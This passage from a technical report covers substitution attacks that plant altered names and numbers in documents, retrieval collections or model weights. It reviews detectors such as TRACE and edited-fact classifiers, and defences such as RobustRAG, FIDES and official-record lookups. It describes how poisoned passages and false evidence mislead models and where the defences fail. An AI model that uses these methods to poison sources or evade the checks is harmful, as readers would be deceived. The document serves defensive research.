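Asking the model the same question several times doesn't reliably detect changed facts either, because an altered article can produce the same wrong answer every time. Even for ordinary errors, how well this method works depends heavily on the model. Pawar and colleagues measured how well disagreement between answers separated correct from incorrect financial summaries, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One measure, based on how similar the answers were, scored 0.750 with GPT-5.4 but 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini.

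### Comparing a claim with outside evidence

To detect an altered source, a checker needs evidence from another source. Aarnes and Setty tested the last step of detection by giving models a claim containing a number, along with evidence from fact-checking sites, and asking whether the claim was true or false. They then altered true claims with the rules described in the section on replacements.

| Model | Unaltered true claims accepted | Random number caught | 10% increase in words caught | Minus sign caught | Hidden number called false |
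|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 47.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 78.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 82.7% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 91.1% | 68.5% | 62.7% | 10.8% |

The two right-hand columns show the most dramatic failures, but they are the least informative about substitution because hiding a number behind hash signs doesn't make a claim false. The best answer would be "can't tell", which the test didn't allow. The models often treated the hash signs as a gap and filled it from the evidence, which is a sensible way to handle damaged text.

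The minus-sign column covers only 51 claims. GPT-5 caught 17 of them (33.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 46%). Models often treated the sign as a misplaced hyphen, and a human editor might well do the same.

The columns for random numbers and 10% increases matter more. Llama 3.3 caught 91% of the random numbers but missed almost a third of the 10% increases. It accepted 86% of true claims with the number in words and 87% with digits, so writing numbers as words didn't cause the misses. Small changes are harder to catch, and the changes that matter to an attacker are often small.

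False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. GPT-5 rejected 24% of the unaltered true claims. Suppose a news service checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 contain a random false number. At these rates, GPT-5 would catch about 45 of the 50 and wrongly reject about 227 of the other 950, so five out of six alarms would be false. Rounding can increase false alarms. Gemini accepted only 44% of true claims when a correct range, such as "between 20 and 30 percent", replaced the exact figure.

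Showing a model examples of altered claims makes it reject more claims, both altered and true. With one example of each type of alteration, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88% of the minus-sign alterations, up from 59%, but it accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%. Whether it is better to include the examples depends on how many flagged claims people have time to check.

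### When the evidence is false too

The models in that test received suitable evidence, but a live checker has to find its own, and an attacker can interfere with both the search and the evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) collected 53 attacks on fact-checking systems. Of these, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence, and two create matching claims and evidence.

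Rewording a claim can be enough to keep a search tool from finding the evidence needed to check it. In one study, a search tool found 90% of the relevant evidence for formal claims but only 72% when the same claims were worded conversationally. Other attacks add invented articles to the evidence or replace important words in genuine evidence. One recent attack targets fact-checking agents that split a claim into parts and explain their verdicts. It uses those explanations to write false evidence against each part, so publishing detailed explanations can help attackers.

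Liu and colleagues found defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks, and only two of those 13 attacks target evidence. One adds irrelevant articles to the collection, and the other removes information from genuine evidence. Neither puts a false name or number into the evidence, so the survey lists no defence against substitutions in evidence.

Outside evidence helps only if it is independent of the altered text. Three news sites that copied an altered press release would all repeat its false figure of 4.2 million. If only one organisation records a fact, such as a patient's potassium result, its record may be the only useful evidence.

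### Tracing an answer to the passages behind it

Another approach is to look for signs of manipulation in how the system arrived at its answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for RAG with a method called TRACE, based on the observation that planted passages tend to push a model towards the same answer.

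For each retrieved passage, TRACE measures how strongly every token affects the model's probability of continuing with "Yes, the answer is:". If xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and y is that continuation, then

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

where the gradient ∇ measures how much the log probability responds to a small change in xᵢ. The method takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the measurement with that phrase as the continuation, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages.

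With these settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on three small open models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the planted answer in 81% of attacks, giving investigators a value to search for. It took about 1.2 seconds per question on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 9 seconds for an older method.

This test used PoisonedRAG with five planted passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages in total. A single altered document can't meet the requirement of four passages, so TRACE would miss it however influential it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that an attacker who plants fewer passages is also less effective. The earlier CorruptRAG results contradict that argument, because one passage with a false correction succeeded 97% of the time.

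TRACE also can't distinguish agreement among genuine passages from agreement among false ones. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. An airline's real phone number, for example, should appear on many pages, so a system that blocks every flagged answer would withhold some of its best-supported ones. The researchers recommend TRACE only as a first screen.

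Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights. A tester without that access can remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. If the answer changes from 4.2 to 2.4 million when a particular passage is missing, that passage probably caused the 4.2 million answer. This method finds a single altered document, which TRACE can't, but it fails when two passages contain the same false value, because when one is removed, the other can still produce the answer.

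### Detecting an edited fact inside a model

When the false fact is in the model's weights, there is no passage to remove. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a model's internal state reveals that a fact has been edited. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, using four editing methods and two sets of facts. They trained a simple classifier on 126 examples, half of them edited. For each fact, the classifier received the numbers in the model's last layer and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens.

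| Editing method | F1 score across models and fact sets |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
| MEND | 54–81% |

The same classifier scored 46% to 50% on unedited models, about the same as guessing. Edits made with ROME are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, which makes them harder to distinguish from edited ones.

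The classifier worked about as well on versions of the models that had received further training, so a tester can train it on edits made to the original model and then use it to check a modified copy. PoisonGPT was GPT-J with a ROME edit, so this method might well have exposed it. But the classifier checks one fact at a time, so someone would have had to test the fact about the Moon.

The high scores depend on knowing the editing method and on the kind of facts in the training examples. For MALMEN edits to GPT-2 XL, the F1 score fell to 7% when the researchers trained the classifier on one of two sets of facts and tested it on the other. Half the facts in the main test were edited, but a real attacker might change one in a million. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be false. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that the fact is wrong, since developers can use the same editing methods to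 correct outdated information.

### Watermarks and machine-text detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies the system that generated a text. Changing a few words usually leaves the watermark intact, so its presence doesn't show that a summary is unaltered.

One common watermark design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model favour one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. A 200-word text without a watermark would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.1. A watermarked summary of the same length might have 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. If an attacker removes four favoured words by changing the bank's name and the fine, the remaining 136 are still 5.1 standard deviations above it. The detector will correctly report that the provider's model wrote nearly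 all of the text. A reader who takes that as proof of accuracy will trust the false figure more than they would have without the watermark.

Detectors of machine-written text estimate who or what wrote a text, which doesn't settle whether it is true. A model can write an accurate summary, and a press release written by a person is still almost entirely human-written after someone falsifies a figure by changing one digit.

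Comparing a text with its original detects such changes. A publisher can issue a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the whole file, and changing 2.4 to 4.2 will produce a different hash. An extra space will also produce a different hash, and the reader needs an authentic copy to identify what changed. Neither the hash nor the copy helps if the figure was already false when the publisher first calculated the hash.

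### News articles with one changed name

Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text Using Factual Knowledge*, measured how well a detector works when it has neither the original article nor a web search. They replaced up to three people, organisations or places in half of a set of genuine news articles. For an article listing investors in the start-up PubNub, GPT-2, an early language model, generated "Samsung" as a replacement for "Relay Ventures". Samsung fits well in the list beside Cisco and Bosch.

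Detectors that look for the style of false news have few clues in these articles, because a journalist wrote almost every word. Researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model that was then the best detector of machine-written text, directly on altered and genuine articles. When only one entity had changed, the model was right 66% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With up to three changes, accuracy rose to between 79% and 84%.

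Jawahar and colleagues then added facts from YAGO, a public database of entities and how they are related. When one entity had been changed, this raised accuracy by less than two points if the replacement was chosen at random, and lowered it slightly if the replacement came from GPT-2. One reason is that many of the new names weren't in the database. Adding these facts would help even less with news, such as an investment a company announced that morning, because no database would contain it yet.

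The detector also rarely located the change. With one altered entity per article, it identified at most about 9% of the altered names, so an editor would usually get a warning with no indication of what to check. Today's models store far more facts than RoBERTa did, but that helps only with facts they have learned or can look up.

### Whether people notice

People do better when they can look things up. Jawahar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Schuster and colleagues in which people identified manipulated text well when they could consult outside sources, such as the internet. But their task was to find manipulation, which isn't why people read AI summaries, and the browsing data on AI Overviews suggests that few readers open the sources.

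Even with the source at hand, people may not check a summary reliably. Kryściński and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare 100 summary sentences with their articles, with three people judging each sentence. Half of the sentences contained errors that summarisers had made without an attacker. The workers spent an average of 225 seconds on each task, but their agreement was low (kappa = 0.16).

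Highlighting the passages that FactCC marked as relevant cut the average time to 178 seconds and raised agreement to 0.25. Most workers found the highlights helpful. But higher agreement doesn't show that the workers were more accurate, because highlights could also lead three people to the same mistake. The highlighted passages came from the article too, so they would have helped a worker confirm an altered fine of 4.2 million.

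Liu and colleagues say too little research has examined whether attacks on fact-checking systems can fool people. To measure this for a particular system, a tester can give three similar groups of readers the same mix of altered and unaltered summaries. One group gets only the summaries, another also gets the source documents, and a third can search the web. Readers should name the fact they think is wrong, because a general feeling that something is off may be unrelated to the substitution. The unaltered summaries show how often readers object to true facts.

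## Reducing the effect of changed facts

Making a model more faithful to its source won't alone stop it from adopting altered facts, because it will also repeat an altered source more reliably. Many published methods for improving RAG and summarisation try to reduce the model's reliance on stored knowledge, but in a substitution attack that knowledge may be the only thing in the system that contradicts the false value.

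### Following the source more closely

The easiest way to make a model follow its source is to tell it to do so. Li and colleagues, who regard restoration as an error, told models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge. This roughly halved restoration in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for embedding-noise replacements.

If somebody had altered those texts to deceive readers, the instruction would have helped the attacker. Without it, GPT-4o's summaries restored the original for 32% of the altered entities they mentioned and repeated the altered version for 64%. Halving the restorations would raise the second figure to about 80% if the summaries repeated the altered version in those cases, or 76% if they left those entities out. The instruction still suits documents such as court transcripts, which a summary shouldn't silently correct.

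Training can build the same preference into a model's weights. Each of the 99,094 items in Faithfulness-QA pairs an altered passage with a question and gives the altered entity as the right answer, so a model trained on the David Soul item would learn to answer "Amritsar". Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the data. But in the test by Song and colleagues, only the summariser trained on altered articles wrote "Portballintrae" instead of "Turkey". Training of this kind teaches a model to adopt a hostile source's substitutions. The dataset also contains the original answers, so a developer could instead train a model to report the passage's answer and mention the conflict.

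A third approach changes how a finished model chooses each token. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, run the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without it, and combine the scores that the two runs give each candidate token:

final score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

Suppose "2.4" scores 2.5 and "4.2" scores 2.0 with the altered article, and they score 3.0 and 0 without it. Ordinary decoding picks "2.4", which restores the true figure. At α = 0.8, the final scores are 1.8 × 2.5 − 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.1 for "2.4" and 1.8 × 2.0 = 3.6 for "4.2", so the model writes the false figure.

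FIDES recalculates α for every token based on how much the two runs disagree about the next token, how far their internal states differ, and how much the model's prediction changes between its middle and last layers. In one test, α averaged 0.84 on the words of the answer and 0.25 on function words such as "the".

Yu and colleagues tested the method on passages with substituted answers. Their main measure, context fidelity, is the share of those questions that the model answers with the substitute, so it is equivalent to an adoption rate. For Llama 3 8B on altered Natural Questions passages, it rose from 70% to 88%. Across four models and three question sets, the gain over ordinary RAG was 14 to 28 points. The method raised context fidelity most where the document and the model disagreed most, which is also where the model's stored knowledge most strongly indicates a substitution. The method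 takes about twice as much computation as ordinary RAG.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES can follow adversarially edited evidence, and they don't present it as a check on truth. It suits a collection whose owner controls every change, such as a company's signed contracts, but is a poor choice for open web pages. A developer could also warn the reader when the two runs disagree strongly about a name or number. Genuine news would trigger the warning too, because the document would often be newer than the model.

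### Choosing the more confident answer

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues tried a simple way to let a model's stored knowledge overrule a document. They asked the model each question with and without the document, averaged the token probabilities of each answer, and kept the answer with the higher average.

This simple version favours the document's answer, because models are nearly always confident when they have a text to copy from. The calibrated version compares how each probability ranks among those the model gives under the same condition, with or without a document. For example, a model might give its own answer a probability of 0.85 and the document's answer 0.95. If 0.85 is higher than 90% of its probabilities without a document, and 0.95 is higher than only 40% of its probabilities with one, the calibrated version keeps the model's own answer.

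| Model | Method | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Raw probabilities | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Calibrated | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Calibrated | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

The bias figures here seem to use the pooled denominator from the section on scoring, so they need doubling to give the share of relevant cases. On that basis, GPT-4o's adoption of false values falls from 61% to 21%, and its rejection of correct documents rises from 4% to 17%. Ignoring documents more often doesn't fully explain the gain, because accuracy was only 57.5% when Wu and colleagues replaced answers at random until prior bias reached the same 8.5%.

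The accuracy column gives equal weight to cases where the document is wrong and cases where the model is wrong. In most real systems, the model is wrong far more often. Suppose exactly one of GPT-4o and the document is right on each of 1,000 questions, and the document is wrong on 50 of them. Without the correction, the model adopts about 30 false values and rejects about 40 true ones, for 70 errors. With it, the model adopts 11 and rejects 162, for 173 errors. By this estimate, which leaves out answers that match neither the document nor the model's original answer, the correction reduces total errors only when the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of such cases.

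A developer could still use the comparison to decide when to warn the reader, since a false warning does less harm than a wrong answer. However it is used, the comparison is little help with a changed fact like Halden Bank's fine, because the model has no correct answer of its own. It also requires running the model a second time and token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

### Steering a model towards correction

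Some models repeat claims that they can recognise as false. Chen and colleagues documented this behaviour in ordinary task requests and proposed two ways to change it without retraining. Both adjust the list of numbers that represents the last token as the model writes.

**Correction Direction Steering** uses pairs of prompts, one where the model corrected a false claim and one where it did not correct the same claim. For each pair, it subtracts the model's activations on the second prompt from those on the first. It averages these differences, scales the result to length 1, multiplies it by 10, and adds it to the activations at a middle layer for every new token. Layer 11 worked best, before the model was committed to complying with the request.

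**Dynamic Payload Amplification** needs no example pairs. It looks for the stretch of the prompt that gets much more attention in late layers than in early ones. This stretch is usually the false claim. The method then averages the lists for the tokens in that stretch and adds the result at the final layer.

The table shows how often the models corrected 134 false premises and their accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

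| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B: corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction Direction Steering | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Dynamic Payload Amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

The rise from 0% to 58.2% overstates the effect because Chen and colleagues chose the 134 premises on which Qwen had failed. The same method gained only 14 points on Llama, whose failures were not used to choose the premises. In a smaller comparison on Qwen, a random direction produced corrections in 10% of cases and the learned direction in 50%, so a small part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

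Steering added almost nothing to running time, but it lowered Qwen's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 17 points. Llama's score rose, so a developer has to measure this side effect on the model they are using. The second method corrected fewer premises on Qwen but didn't lower either model's score.

The false claims were in users' requests, so these results don't show what either method would do with an altered article. The main results also don't include how often a steered model wrongly disputes a true statement. A tester should run both methods on original documents as well, and count every new objection to a true fact. Both methods need access to the model's internal states, which rules out most commercial services, and neither can help if the model doesn't know the correct fact.

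### Answering from each passage separately

When a RAG system puts all its retrieved passages into one prompt, a single planted passage, such as a false correction, can influence how the model reads the others.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits the effect of changed facts by separating the passages. It divides them into groups, often with one passage each, and prompts the model to answer from each group alone or reply "I don't know". It then extracts the keywords from every answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops those that appear in few answers. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages. For longer texts, another version adds up the groups' probabilities for each possible next token.

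A planted passage that cites several authorities, like those by Lu and colleagues, therefore still gets only one vote.

Suppose a system retrieves five passages about Halden Bank's fine and takes a simple majority vote:

| Passages | Votes for 2.4 million | Votes for 4.2 million | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered, four genuine | 4 | 1 | 2.4 million |
| Three altered, two genuine | 2 | 3 | 4.2 million |
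| Two altered, three genuine, but only one genuine passage states the fine | 1 | 2 | 4.2 million |

A tester can use the genuine passages alone to work out when the right answer is safe. If the leading answer is ahead of the next by more votes than the attacker has passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. The first row meets this condition, with a lead of four votes against one attacker passage, but the second does not, with a lead of two votes against three passages.

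The problem in the last row is common, because many retrieved passages don't contain the answer, as Zhang and colleagues found on Natural Questions. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones state the fact.

RobustRAG's keyword count would treat the second row differently from a simple vote. If a keyword needs two votes to be kept, both figures are kept, and the model has to choose between them without seeing any passages. As in scoring, the program has to put numbers in a standard form before counting, or different ways of writing the true figure would split its votes.

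Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cut the success rate of planted passages and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text said. They mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG needs a separate model call for each group of passages, plus one for the final answer.

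*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of those calls by comparing passages before the model answers. It forms many small subsets of the retrieved passages, turns each into an embedding and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. It then builds the model's input from the subset at the centre. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, attacks on MS MARCO questions succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

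The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of altered passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs. Two altered passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. Substitutions pose a bigger difficulty because the guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the combined embedding. Changing 2.4 to 4.2 in a copied article hardly moves the embedding, so the system could stay within the limit and still report the wrong fine.

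Other defences filter out suspicious passages. Tan and colleagues point out that filters that rely on the model's own knowledge, such as TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, do badly on subjects where that knowledge is limited. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) criticises filters in general because they depend on detecting a planted text before it affects the answer, and attackers can write texts to get past them. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) objects that RobustRAG, which uses voting, needs genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones, and that its extra model calls make it too slow for real-time use.

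### Why copies shouldn't get separate votes

Three pages that copied the same altered press release count as one piece of evidence, because a single change explains all three. Suppose each of three reporters has a 10% chance of misreporting the amount of a fine. If they work independently, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time, and they will rarely agree on the same wrong figure. If two copy the first, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, always with the same figure.

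When three altered passages outvote two genuine ones, counting origins instead of pages can reverse the result. If the three altered passages all copied one press release, while one genuine passage comes from the regulator and the other from a reporter who attended the hearing, the genuine figure of 2.4 million has two origins and the altered figure of 4.2 million has one. But if the reporter copied the regulator's notice, each figure has one origin, so the vote is tied and the system should report the disagreement.

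A program can check whether pages share an origin by comparing their wording, publication times, site owners and cited sources. It will catch close copies more easily than rewritten ones. An attacker who gives each page a different author and style can still make one origin count as several, so counting origins works best alongside a list of organisations known to maintain the fact.

### Scoring sources by how well they agree

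*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a system that judges whole sources before summarising them. To score one source, the system writes a draft from other sources and splits it into separate claims. A model then records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. Because the draft leaves out the source being scored, whoever wrote that source can't use it to add easy claims to the test.

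The score for two sources is how often they take the same position on the same claim, minus how often their positions match on different claims. Taking the same position on every claim therefore doesn't raise their score. If two colluding pages contradict every claim, both rates are 100%, so their score is zero. The system drops sources whose average score is below a threshold and writes the summary from the rest.

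Jiang and colleagues gave the system a mix of four reliable texts, one very short correct text, one plausible false text and one false text with hidden instructions. On ClashEval questions, 77.1% of its summaries gave the right answer, compared with 15.6% for an ordinary summary and 38.4% when the system kept only claims that most sources supported. On Natural Questions, the figures were 72.3%, 25.1% and 38.6%. Part of the gain must come from removing the text with hidden instructions, and substitution attacks don't need such instructions. The method used about 300,000 tokens per question, which cost about $0.07.

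The theory assumes that sources make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, but the reliable texts were all paraphrases of one reference answer, so their agreement was not independent. Jiang and colleagues also tested four colluding sources, which all received scores near zero, but those sources contradicted everything. Sources that agreed on a believable but false fine and were accurate about everything else would be a much harder test.

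A single substitution also lowers a source's score only slightly. If an altered article is wrong on one claim in 20, the paper's formula reduces its expected score by about 10%, so the article could easily stay above the threshold. The proof of the strongest guarantee excludes sources that misreport only a tiny share of claims. Source scores are therefore better for removing a scam page than for catching one changed digit in a respectable article. To catch the changed digit, the system has to compare the sources on that claim alone.

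### Checking critical values

Most of these remedies work only if the model has learned the fact or several genuine passages state it. A system can't rely on either condition for a value that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as a patient's dose or a payment account, so it should look the value up.

A developer can check critical values against official records. The developer first lists these values and the organisation that maintains each one, such as a regulator for fines or a hospital laboratory for test results. When a summary or answer contains a listed value, a program identifies the person or company, preferably by a registration or patient number, because two banks can have similar names. The program then retrieves the official value with its unit and date, and compares it with the output. If they match, the program inserts the retrieved value directly, so the model can't mistype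 it.

The lookup must not rely on the suspect text, because a link in an altered press release may lead to the attacker's copy of the register. Records can be out of date or wrong, and someone has to maintain the connection to each one, so the method suits a short list of values. If the record shows that a company has no support number, as with Swiggy, the system should report that instead of searching for one.

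**The exact source text.** A system can show the source sentence that contains a fact beside its own version. A program should copy that sentence from the stored document, because a model asked to quote it may change it. Readers who see the whole sentence may notice an inconsistency, such as 4.2 million given as 12% of a 20 million profit. They can also see whether the summariser changed a true figure, but the sentence won't reveal a consistent change in the source itself. It should appear next to the answer without a click, since so few people open the sources of AI Overviews.

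When two sources give different values for a critical fact, the answer should include both, with the source and date of each: "The article puts the fine at 4.2 million euros; the regulator's register lists 2.4 million." The program should first check whether both values refer to the same thing, because a court may have reduced the fine on appeal. An attacker can still plant a page to cast doubt on a true figure, but showing the conflict at least gives readers a reason to check.

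Phone numbers and bank account numbers need a stricter rule. If a system gives both the real number and the scam number, as Google's AI Mode did for Royal Caribbean, the caller has to guess which is which. For values that people act on immediately, the system should give only the value in the official record. If it can't reach the record, it should give none and explain why.

### Matching remedies to points of attack

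*DenialRAG* (2026) tests five defences, including RobustRAG and TrustRAG, and notes that all of them act after somebody has poisoned the collection. Limits on who can add or edit documents act earlier and should accompany every remedy in the table. They don't stop an attacker who rewrites passages after retrieval, because that attacker can change all five retrieved passages and win any vote among them. To prevent that, the operator has to secure the systems that handle passages between the search and the prompt, such as a cache.

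| Remedy | Altered document from the user | Planted passages | False fact in training or weights | Answer changed on its way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, training or decoding for adherence | Makes adoption more likely | Makes adoption more likely | Helps if the supplied text is true | No effect |
| Comparing confidence | Helps if the model knows the fact | Helps if the model knows the fact | Can favour the false fact | No effect |
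| Steering towards correction | May help if the model knows the fact | May help if the model knows the fact | Can bring out the false fact | No effect |
| Separate answers and a vote | No help with a single document | Helps while genuine origins outnumber false ones | Helps if the passages are true | No effect |
| Scoring sources | No help with a single document | Helps against mostly false pages, less against one changed value | Little effect | No effect |
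| Official record | Helps if the record covers the value | Helps if the record covers the value | Helps if the record covers the value | Helps only if the user's side does the lookup |
| Exact source text | Shows the altered text, which may contain clues | Shows the altered text, which may contain clues | Exposes an answer that departs from a true source | Helps if the text comes from the user's own copy |
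| Reporting conflicts | Needs a second source | Helps if a genuine source is among the results | Helps if the system compares the answer with a true source | Helps only if the user's side does the comparison |
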